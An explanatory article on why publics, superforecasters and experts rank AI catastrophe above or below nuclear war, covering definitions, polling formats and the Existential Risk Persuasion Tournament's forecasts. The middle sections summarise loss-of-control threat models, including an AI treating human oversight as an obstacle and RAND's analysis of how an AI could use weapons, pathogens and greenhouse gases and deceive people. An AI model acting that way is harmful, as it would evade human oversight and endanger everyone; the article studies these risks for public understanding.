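# Why communities rank AI catastrophe above or below nuclear war

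## What is being compared when people rank AI catastrophe against nuclear war?

Nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) might each kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. Worry about machines escaping human control is almost as old, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both expressed it, but wide public debate about it began in the 2020s. Communities rank the two dangers differently. In polls that compare them, most members of the public say nuclear war is more likely to cause human extinction, whereas forecasters and specialists who give probabilities usually rate extinction by AI as more likely.

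The best-known statement to set the two side by side is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The sentence uses the word "extinction" for AI but not for nuclear war, and a person can sign it without any view on which of the two is likelier or worse.

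### Extinction, global catastrophe, existential catastrophe

A forecasting question about extinction needs a definition that a judge could apply. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 humans were left. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, described a stricter standard in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team counted only a complete wipeout, reasoning that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would not meet either definition, because it would leave more than 800,000 alive.

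Global catastrophe has no agreed threshold. The XPT defined it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or around 800 million people today. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, also mentions a far lower threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Covid-19 probably met that threshold but fell far short of the tournament's. The choice of threshold can affect an estimate more than everything else combined. The median forecast among the XPT's superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts on short-run questions) was a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, more than fifty times their median of 0.074% for nuclear extinction.

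Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the three ideas in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to die. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would count, as would a lasting dystopia. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion still partly unclear. For instance, philosophers can define it as a loss of expected value or as a loss of potential, which are different things.

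This matters more for AI than for nuclear war, because an AI system might take control of the future from people without killing them. The largest survey of AI researchers, in 2023, asked one group for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The question combined extinction with disempowerment, so the 5% is a poor match for the tournament's figure on nuclear extinction.

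### How each could kill on that scale

A nuclear weapon releases its energy as heat, a shock wave and radiation. The heat can start fires kilometres away, the shock wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires, and a burst at or near the ground throws up debris that falls back as radioactive fallout, the most dangerous of it within a day. A nuclear war could also starve people on other continents if enough cities burned fiercely enough to send soot into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years, dimming the sun, cooling the land and cutting harvests. This is the "nuclear winter" hypothesis. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling in which a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, and rival modelling in which far less soot reaches the stratosphere and the effects are milder. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a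 review that the US Congress ordered and that did not cover fallout, found large uncertainties at every step, from the choice of targets to the behaviour of food markets, and these accumulate. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would badly weaken humanity's ability to cope with whatever came next.

AI catastrophe has no single mechanism of that kind. In loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only with extreme sacrifice or not at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, this would require systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The scenario ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction involves a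 system with superhuman planning ability that treats human oversight as an obstacle and alters the planet's environment for its own ends, and people die because its goals do not include protecting them. A person or group could also use AI to do deliberate harm without any loss of control, most plausibly by making a pathogen. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, although a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skills. Based on evidence up to December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the capabilities that loss of control would require, at levels too low to cause it. It also reports that some experts find human extinction from later systems plausible, while others expect that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

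Vermeer's team at RAND started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then examined how an AI intent on killing everyone could use nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. A combination of pathogens could perhaps approach total lethality, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain very potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team concluded that, to succeed, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, be able to recruit or deceive humans for long enough, and be able to keep going without them. They assessed whether extinction is feasible but did not estimate its probability. Their first requirement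 is also hard to reconcile with the scenario in which an indifferent AI causes extinction as a side effect.

### A nuclear war that AI helps to start

Vermeer treated a nuclear war launched by AI as one route to AI catastrophe, but someone else could count the same war as a nuclear weapons risk. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present systems could help to trigger such a war by amplifying leaders' cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information during a crisis. The United States is modernising the network it uses to detect attacks and command its nuclear forces. Its early-warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how AI could change the way they process, verify and present information. The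 Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is being integrated into these systems without the necessary safeguards.

Others see less danger. Researchers at RAND accept that bad or hawkish advice from AI tools could make miscalculation more likely, but they doubt that such advice would directly set off a major war, because leaders usually try to manage crises, deterrence still works and humans remain in the loop. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see opportunities as well as risks in using AI in the nuclear chain of command. If they are right, some uses of AI might lower the chance of nuclear war, and a full account of AI's effect on that chance would have to include the decreases as well as the increases.

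A forecaster's ranking can depend on how she classifies a nuclear war that AI helps to start. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she gives 3% to a nuclear catastrophe in which AI plays no part, 2% to an AI catastrophe without nuclear weapons, and 2% to the overlap, a nuclear war that AI helps to start. If she counts the overlap as nuclear war, nuclear war leads by 5% to 2%. If she counts it as an AI catastrophe, AI leads by 4% to 3%, even though her beliefs are the same. The order flips whenever the overlap is larger than the gap between the other two probabilities, so classification matters most when those two are close. If she counts the overlap under both headings, she gets 5% and 4%, which add up to more than her 7% total.

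Published studies differ in how they classify a nuclear war that AI helps cause. The XPT question referred to the use of nuclear weapons rather than "nuclear war", partly so that an attack by terrorists would count. A nuclear war that began with an AI error would presumably count as nuclear under that wording, since the question specifies the weapon and not the cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh, by contrast, lists AI's contribution to military escalation among the pathways to AI catastrophe. Poll respondents who get no instruction have to decide for themselves how to classify such a war, if they think of it.

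### Four things a ranking can measure

Even with the outcomes and the overlap settled, "which is the bigger risk?" has at least four readings. The question can be about probability (how likely the event is within some period), severity (how bad things would get if it happened), worry (how worried a person feels about it), or priority (the share of public money or effort a person thinks it should get).

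An invented respondent shows how these come apart. Call her Ruth.

| Question to Ruth | Nuclear war | AI | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 | 6% | 3% | Nuclear war |
| Severity: the chance that such a catastrophe, once it happens, kills everyone | 1% | 20% | AI |
| Worry, from 0 to 10 | 8 | 3 | Nuclear war |
| Priority: her split of an extra 100 dollars of public money | 30 | 70 | AI |

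Ruth's answers are consistent. She grew up with air-raid drills, and nuclear war still frightens her in a way that software does not. She gives the larger share of the money to AI because she believes governments already spend heavily on preventing nuclear war and the next dollar would achieve more elsewhere. Her first two answers also imply a fifth ranking that is not in the table. Multiplying them gives a 0.06% chance of extinction by nuclear war and a 0.6% chance of extinction by AI. She therefore thinks nuclear war is twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but AI is ten times as likely to cause extinction. A newspaper could report either comparison as her view of "the bigger threat".

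Claims about priority are sometimes restated as claims about size. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is about priority, but the headline announcing it described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". That reads as a claim about the size of the risk, which many signatories may not agree with.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some direct evidence that people separate the probability of an AI catastrophe from the priority it deserves. It reports a poll of 89 people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who leads an institute that warns of extinction by AI, about his book on the subject. Before the talk, 57% of them put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or more, while 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At least a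 third of them therefore endorsed the priority while putting the probability below 40%. The percentages are weak evidence of what other people think, because the respondents chose to attend a talk with an alarming title and the probability question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents could also agree with the statement without ranking AI above or below nuclear war.

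### The communities

The rankings in the following sections come from groups that answered different questions in different settings. Members of the general public answer polls, usually spending a few seconds on each question, and pollsters can divide the same samples by politics and religion. The case for listening to superforecasters rests on their record with questions that resolve within months or a few years. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on the various dangers and had the two groups debate their estimates and try to persuade each other.

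Data on AI researchers' views come mostly from surveys of people who have published in the field. Knowing how current systems work helps them somewhat in judging what later ones might do, but few have any training in forecasting or the study of catastrophes. Nuclear specialists are scarcer in the data. Only 13 people gave the XPT's estimates of nuclear catastrophe as experts on that subject, compared with 88 superforecasters. Effective altruists belong to a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them consider preventing human extinction a top priority. They have tended from the start to ask which risks should take priority, whereas pollsters are more likely to ask how worried people are. These groups also overlap, so the same person might be counted as a voter in one study and an AI researcher in another.

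## How does the general public rank the two?

In polls about human extinction, nuclear war comes out well ahead of AI, however the question is worded. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult US citizens to choose up to three of eleven causes as the "most likely to cause human extinction". According to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% chose nuclear war and 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence". AI came fifth, behind climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%), and about level with volcanoes and tsunamis (15%).

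Nuclear war led in every age group, income band and region, and Democrats and Republicans chose it equally often, to within a point. Adults under 30 chose AI about twice as often as those aged 65 and over (21% against 11%), but they also chose nuclear war slightly more often than the older group did. Six weeks later YouGov repeated the question in *The Rapture* (2025), a survey mostly about the belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven when the world ends. In that survey, 51% chose nuclear war and 12% chose AI, which fell just behind "a religious apocalypse". The drop for nuclear war is within sampling error, and the drop for AI is at the edge of it.

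Results are similar in other Western countries. In August 2025, YouGov also asked the question in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Across these countries and the United States, YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports 53–65% for nuclear war and 9–16% for AI, with the American figure at the top of the AI range. In Britain, where YouGov has tracked the question since 2016, its *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports 55% for nuclear war and 17% for AI.

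Several polls gave people a different task. In April 2023 YouGov had Americans rate nine possible causes of extinction one at a time. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the think tank Rethink Priorities asked people to name three causes without showing them a list. In an American poll the year before, it had let each person choose only one. The polling company Ipsos (2026) asks Americans which catastrophe worries them most, with "World War 3" and "killer robots" among the options. AI ranks higher in one large survey, the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026), but it covers threats to people's own countries and doesn't mention extinction.

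| Pollster and date | Respondents | Task | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 US citizens | Pick up to three likeliest causes of extinction from a list | 55% | 16% |
| YouGov, September 2025 | 1,101 US citizens | Same | 51% | 12% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Adults in nine Western countries | Same | 53–65% | 9–16% |
| YouGov, 2023 | British adults | Same | 55% | 17% |
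| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 US citizens | Rate concern about each cause (share very or somewhat concerned) | 66% | 46% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Same people | Rate the likelihood of each cause (share saying at least somewhat likely) | 70% | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | Choose the single likeliest cause of extinction | 42% | 4% |
| Ipsos, April 2026 | 1,082 US adults | Choose the one catastrophe that worries you most | 21% ("World War 3") | 2% ("killer robots") |
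| Munich Security Conference, November 2025 | 11,099 adults in 11 countries | Rate 32 risks to your own country on five scales | 23rd in the G7 | 17th in the G7 |

### How the format changes the gap

Nuclear war's share is about ten times AI's when people can choose only one cause, a little over three times when they can choose three, and about one and a half times when they rate each cause alone. The gap in percentage points doesn't reflect the difference between the first two formats, since it is 38 points in the choose-one poll and 39 in the American choose-three poll.

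A choose-one question records only each person's top choice, so someone who thinks AI is almost as likely as nuclear war to end humanity counts the same as someone who thinks the idea is absurd. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll of Americans, only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, the lowest share for any of the five specific causes offered. But 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, so at least four in five of that group must have chosen something else as the most likely cause.

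Letting people pick three causes instead of one helps a cause that many take seriously but few put first, though the causes still compete. Rating each cause separately removes that competition, because someone can be "somewhat concerned" about AI without being any less concerned about nuclear weapons. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, and 17% were not that concerned about any of them. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, but only 2% chose alien invasion from YouGov's pick-three list in 2025. Separate ratings raise the figures for almost every cause, and proportionally most for the unpopular ones, so AI looks much closer to nuclear war in this format than in any other.

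Some groups seem almost as concerned about AI as about nuclear weapons. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity and 70% about nuclear weapons doing so. Among people who never used the tools, the figures were 37% and 69%. Under-30s were twice as likely as over-65s to be concerned about AI (60% against 30%), but concern about nuclear weapons didn't vary with age.

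Polls from different years are hard to compare because opinion may have changed between them. YouGov's 2023 British survey partly avoids this problem because it included both kinds of question. On the pick-three question, nuclear war led AI by 55% to 17%. When YouGov asked about each threat separately, 88% wanted the government to develop realistic contingency plans for nuclear war and 64% wanted them for robots and AI. The ratio falls from more than three to less than one and a half. Part of that fall must come from the second question's focus on planning, which is closer to priority than to probability. A person might want plans for a threat they consider remote, and 62% wanted them for meteorites.

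Fewer people mention AI when there is no list to choose from. In 2023, 17% of Britons picked it from YouGov's list. When Rethink Priorities asked Britons a year later to name causes themselves, an estimated 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters (10%). The causes still came in much the same order as in YouGov's poll. One plausible reason for AI's lower share is that a list reminds people of it. YouGov found in 2023 that 17% of Britons thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential when AI came up, while 52% thought of everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society. The surveys also differ in that Rethink Priorities set a limit of 100 years and YouGov set none, and that free answers have to be sorted into categories, which is hard to do with a reply such as "war".

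The share of people who choose a threat also depends on what else is on the list. When Ipsos asked Americans about catastrophes in 2024, it offered five options, and 25% chose World War 3. In 2025 it added the collapse of US democracy and a civil war, which together drew 33%. World War 3 fell to 16%, climate change from 19% to 9%, and economic collapse from 33% to 17%. Ipsos' *Most Americans are worried about an apocalypse. But different ones* acknowledges that the added options broke the trend line. Nobody can tell how much of the nine-point fall for World War 3 came from people changing their minds and how much came from the longer list. Splitting "nuclear war" into "nuclear weapons" and "world war", as YouGov did in April 2023, might similarly shrink its lead in a poll that allows only one choice. The split didn't visibly reduce concern when people rated each threat separately, with 66%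 concerned about each.

### Why people worry more about a named cause than about extinction

In an April 2023 survey, YouGov first asked about the possible end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. When it later asked about specific causes, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons could end the human race, and 46% that AI could.

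As judgements of probability, these answers would be incoherent, because extinction from all causes together must be at least as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. YouGov describes the result as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a specific event more likely than a broader event that includes it. The usual explanation is that detail makes an event easier to picture. People asked about "the end of the human race" have to work out how it might happen, and many won't do that in the few seconds they spend on the question. The phrase "nuclear weapons" gives them a cause, one they have seen in films and news footage throughout their lives.

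Some of the respondents may have been consistent, however, because concern differs from probability. They could have read "How concerned are you about the possibility?" as asking how much it worried them, given how likely they thought it was, or as asking how bad it would be. The survey also asked the general question alongside questions about humanity ending within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years. A person who had just been thinking about the next million years might feel fairly relaxed about extinction and still worry about nuclear weapons, which could kill her next week.

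Naming a cause did not always raise concern. Concern was lower for an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) and aliens (25%) than for extinction in general (43%). It was 23 points higher for nuclear weapons than for extinction in general, but only 3 points higher for AI, which is about the poll's margin of error. If naming a vivid mechanism is what raises concern, it did so strongly for nuclear weapons and little or not at all for AI, so part of the 20-point gap between them could be an effect of the poll's format.

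The figure for AI at least seems robust to the surrounding questions. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 US adults the same question about concern, right after asking whether AI would overtake human intelligence and quoting fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that this would frighten people. In the second poll, YouGov removed those cues, let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible (10% did), and still found that 46% were concerned.

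### Why a pick-three result is not a probability

The figures of 55% for nuclear war and 16% for AI are the shares of people who picked each cause. Each person could pick up to three, so the shares in the August 2025 poll add up to 208% before counting the "don't knows". The figures therefore don't show that the public thinks nuclear war is 55% likely to end humanity, or about three and a half times as likely as AI to do so.

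The shares also don't measure how much likelier people think one risk is than another. Suppose everyone in a sample puts the chance of extinction by nuclear war at 5%, by climate change at 4%, by a pandemic at 3% and by AI at 2.9%. They all pick the first three, so nuclear war scores 100% and AI scores 0%, although everyone thinks nuclear war is less than twice as likely as AI to cause extinction. Now suppose they put nuclear war at 5%, AI at 0.001% and everything else lower still. If they all pick three risks, nuclear war and AI both score 100%. These hypothetical cases show that almost any ratio of shares is compatible with almost any ratio of probabilities.

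In YouGov's British polling, the share of people who put AI among their top three extinction threats was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, then rose to 17% over the next 15 months. The public as a whole did not grow more pessimistic about extinction in those 15 months, as the share expecting an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at 9–11%.

A pick-three poll doesn't show exactly how many people rank nuclear war above AI. In the American poll of August 2025, at least 39% did, because 55% picked nuclear war and no more than 16% can have picked both. Up to 16% may have ranked AI higher. The answers of people who picked both or neither don't show which they ranked higher. Nuclear war leads in every extinction poll, so it is very likely that more people rank it above AI than below, but measuring the exact split would require a head-to-head question.

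Asking people for a percentage would seem to be the obvious remedy, though numerical answers bring distortions of their own.

### How much the news matters

The share of people who choose nuclear war can change quickly. YouGov asked 1,747 British adults its pick-three question on 21–23 January 2022 (*Human extinction 2022*, 2022), and 43% chose nuclear war, about the same as the 42% who chose climate change. When YouGov asked again after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% chose nuclear war and 41% chose climate change, and the figures for the other causes had hardly changed. A rise for one cause could have crowded others out of people's three picks, but evidently enough respondents had a pick to spare.

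Some rise was reasonable, since the invasion made a nuclear exchange more likely. A rise of 18 points is harder to justify, because the question had no time limit, and one month's news shouldn't much change the answer to what will eventually cause human extinction. By 2023 the figure had fallen back to 55%.

Ipsos polled Americans at a similar moment, on 7–8 April 2026, during the crisis over Iran. It asked what they worried about most "in terms of both the severity and the likelihood of it happening". According to Ipsos' *World War III is Americans' new top apocalyptic worry*, President Trump had threatened shortly beforehand to end an entire civilisation. His deadline passed while people were still answering, and a temporary ceasefire followed. The share choosing World War 3 rose from 16% to 21%. Despite the article's title, it came second, behind a total collapse of the US economy at 23%.

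"Killer robots" got 2% in April 2026, after 2% in 2024 and 3% in 2025. Their share stayed low even though, in the same surveys, the share of people familiar with AI who used generative AI often or sometimes rose from 42% in March 2024 to 59% in April 2026. In Ipsos' *An economic meltdown is the doomsday Americans fear the most. Here’s why*, Greg Gwiasda, a behavioural scientist at the company, explains economic collapse's first place in 2024 by pointing to accessibility bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes to mind easily. People see economic news every day, and the same would be true of war news in April 2026. This bias may also help explain why so few people chose killer robots, though Ipsos didn't test the idea.

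This poll is the weakest guide in the table to how people rank nuclear war against AI. A third world war might stay conventional, and it might leave billions of survivors. "Killer robots" is a film phrase that fits badly with an AI system escaping control, and worse with a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus. A respondent who was seriously worried about either could easily dismiss the robots as a joke. The 2% also looks low next to results from questions about AI alone. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, September 2026) reported a US poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome. The same public could give both results, because one question asks for the top worry and the other asks only whether there is a risk.

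### When the question is not about extinction

The Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security, commissions a yearly survey of the G7 countries and Brazil, China, India and South Africa. In November 2025, respondents in the G7 countries ranked "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" 17th out of 32 risks and the "use of nuclear weapons by an aggressor" 23rd. Respondents in the other four countries ranked AI 18th and nuclear weapons 26th. In 2021, both groups had ranked nuclear weapons above AI.

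The Munich Security Conference's method for building its index partly explains this. Respondents rate how great a risk each item poses to their own country, how soon it is likely to happen, how bad the damage would be, whether the risk is growing, and how well prepared the country is. The index puts each answer on a scale from 0 to 10 and weights the five averages equally in a score out of 100, so severity counts for only a fifth of the total. A hypothetical risk that scores 9 for severity and 3 on everything else gets 42, while one that scores 5 on everything gets 50. If people don't expect a nuclear attack soon, it could rank below AI even if every respondent thought it by far the worse event. The AI item is also broad enough to include lost jobs and faked videos, whereas the nuclear item describes a single kind of attack.

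Surveys that ask about each risk separately can mislead in a simpler way, because the questions may measure different things. In August 2024 pollsters questioned 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia for The Elders, a group of former world leaders. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 60% saw AI as a significant threat and 58% saw nuclear weapons as a source of insecurity. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a person who considers nuclear weapons a grave threat may still believe that her own country is safer for having them, and so would not count towards the 58%. The summary also says that respondents ranked nuclear risks above pandemics, which 71% called a significant threat. If so, nuclear weapons probably outranked AI in those five countries as well.

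## How do forecasters and specialists rank them?

Forecasters and specialists put percentages on the two risks, which makes their rankings clearer than a poll's. The most useful source is the XPT, a 2022 tournament whose participants had months to think and argue before settling on probabilities for AI and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about how likely extinction is, but both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it. However, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

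### How the tournament worked

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, ran the tournament with colleagues. In their recruitment call, *participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, they asked for people who had studied existential risks, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers, as well as people who study existential risk in general.

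The experts were not a random sample of their fields. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters), and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction or worried about it.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting process with four stages. Participants first submitted forecasts individually. They then joined an online team made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and participants debated and revised again. Finally, participants saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise one last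 time. They typically spent dozens of hours on this, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group persuaded the other much.

The organisers could promise prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction by 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Each forecaster also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more for closer predictions. Suppose an AI expert believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100 but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.5%. She enters both numbers, and her reward depends on how close the second is to the superforecasters' actual median. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

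Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict each other's forecasts, which may or may not be related to how well they predict events. Participants who scored well on it gave lower probabilities for every source of extinction. Among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people), the median for extinction by AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. That might reflect better judgement, or just that superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

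Participants answered some or all of 59 questions. They gave probabilities of extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the table shows the medians from the final stage.

| Outcome | Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by AI | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
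| Extinction by nuclear weapons | Superforecasters (88) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction by nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts (13) | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters (88) | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
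| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | Nuclear experts (13) | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

### AI leads on extinction

Experts gave probabilities of extinction by 2100 that were seven to eight times as high as the superforecasters', both for AI (3% against 0.38%) and for nuclear weapons (0.55% against 0.074%). But both groups ranked AI above nuclear weapons by almost the same ratio, 5.5 for experts and 5.1 for superforecasters. Part of the gap between the groups seems to have little to do with either technology. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks, so some people may think the world is more fragile than others do.

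The superforecasters' ratio is sounder than the experts' because 88 of the 89 superforecasters answered each question, so nearly all of them rated both risks. The experts' ratio compares AI experts' estimates for AI with 13 nuclear experts' estimates for nuclear weapons, and each panel may take its own subject more seriously than outsiders do. Experts from other fields gave nuclear extinction a median of 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure. If the AI experts in that group also put it at 0.19%, their own ratio would be about 16 to 1 rather than 5 to 1, but a nuclear expert who doubted that AI was dangerous might have ranked nuclear war above AI.

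Medians also don't show how individuals ranked the two. Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk could be higher for AI than for nuclear war even if many of them thought nuclear war was the more likely cause.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 478 members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% for nuclear war and 2% for AI. Nuclear war led in the polls where people picked from a list, but not in this survey, where they gave percentages. Many respondents probably chose small round numbers, which leave little room to express a difference between two unlikely events.

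### Superforecasters reverse the order for catastrophe

Superforecasters think nuclear weapons are more likely than AI to kill more than 10% of humanity, with median estimates of 4% and 2.13%. Experts still think AI is more likely to do so, at 12% to 8%, but the ratio is much smaller than for extinction. Superforecasters can rank AI higher for extinction and nuclear weapons higher for catastrophe without contradiction if they think an AI catastrophe is much more likely than a nuclear one to leave almost nobody alive. Their medians imply that the chance of this is roughly 18% for an AI catastrophe and 2% for a nuclear one.

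The teams' written arguments help explain the difference. Forecasters stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone by either means. A nuclear war between great powers would hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest, and probably nobody would target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Several teams made a similar argument about AI. One wrote that a system that saw some humans as rivals would have little reason to track down uncontacted tribes, just as it would have little reason to exterminate the world's raccoons.

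Forecasters with higher estimates for AI replied with arguments that have no close nuclear equivalent. An advanced system might invent weapons nobody has imagined. It might also kill people in remote places without seeking them out, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. A nuclear war, by contrast, can harm distant survivors after the warheads explode only through fallout, a colder climate and the collapse of trade. Forecasters disagreed sharply about how severe a nuclear winter would be, and some suspected that arms control campaigners had shaped the research. The Institute thinks this disagreement may explain why experts and superforecasters were further apart on nuclear extinction than on nuclear catastrophe.

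While nuclear weapons already exist, much of the argument about AI concerned whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive soon enough, whether they would be misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend), and whether people would give them control of anything important. A forecaster who doubts any of these will give AI a low probability of catastrophe, even if she believes one would be hard to survive.

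Forecasters couldn't get a firm number for nuclear catastrophe from history either. The most common base rate was zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Some forecasters used the "rule of three", which says that if something hasn't happened in *n* years, its annual probability is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that ceiling is about 4% a year. At a constant 4% a year, a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95% likely, so the rule excludes very little. Others counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. One team noted that the choice of base rate changed the answer by a factor of ten or more.

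### The order also depends on the date

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. The experts' median estimates for extinction by 2030 were the same for both risks, but by 2050 their median for AI was about nine times as high. Experts also thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and AI more likely by 2050 and 2100. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the more likely cause of a catastrophe by all three dates.

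These changes mostly reflect when forecasters expected dangerous AI to exist. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or transform the world as profoundly as such systems would. On that assumption, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are lower than those in the table because not everyone answered the later survey.) The question about extinction under AGI did not specify AI as the cause, so some of the increase could come from other dangers in a world with AGI.

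Participants finished updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters by more. A superforecaster who now expects AGI sooner, but has not otherwise changed her views, would presumably put AI further ahead of nuclear war than she did in 2022.

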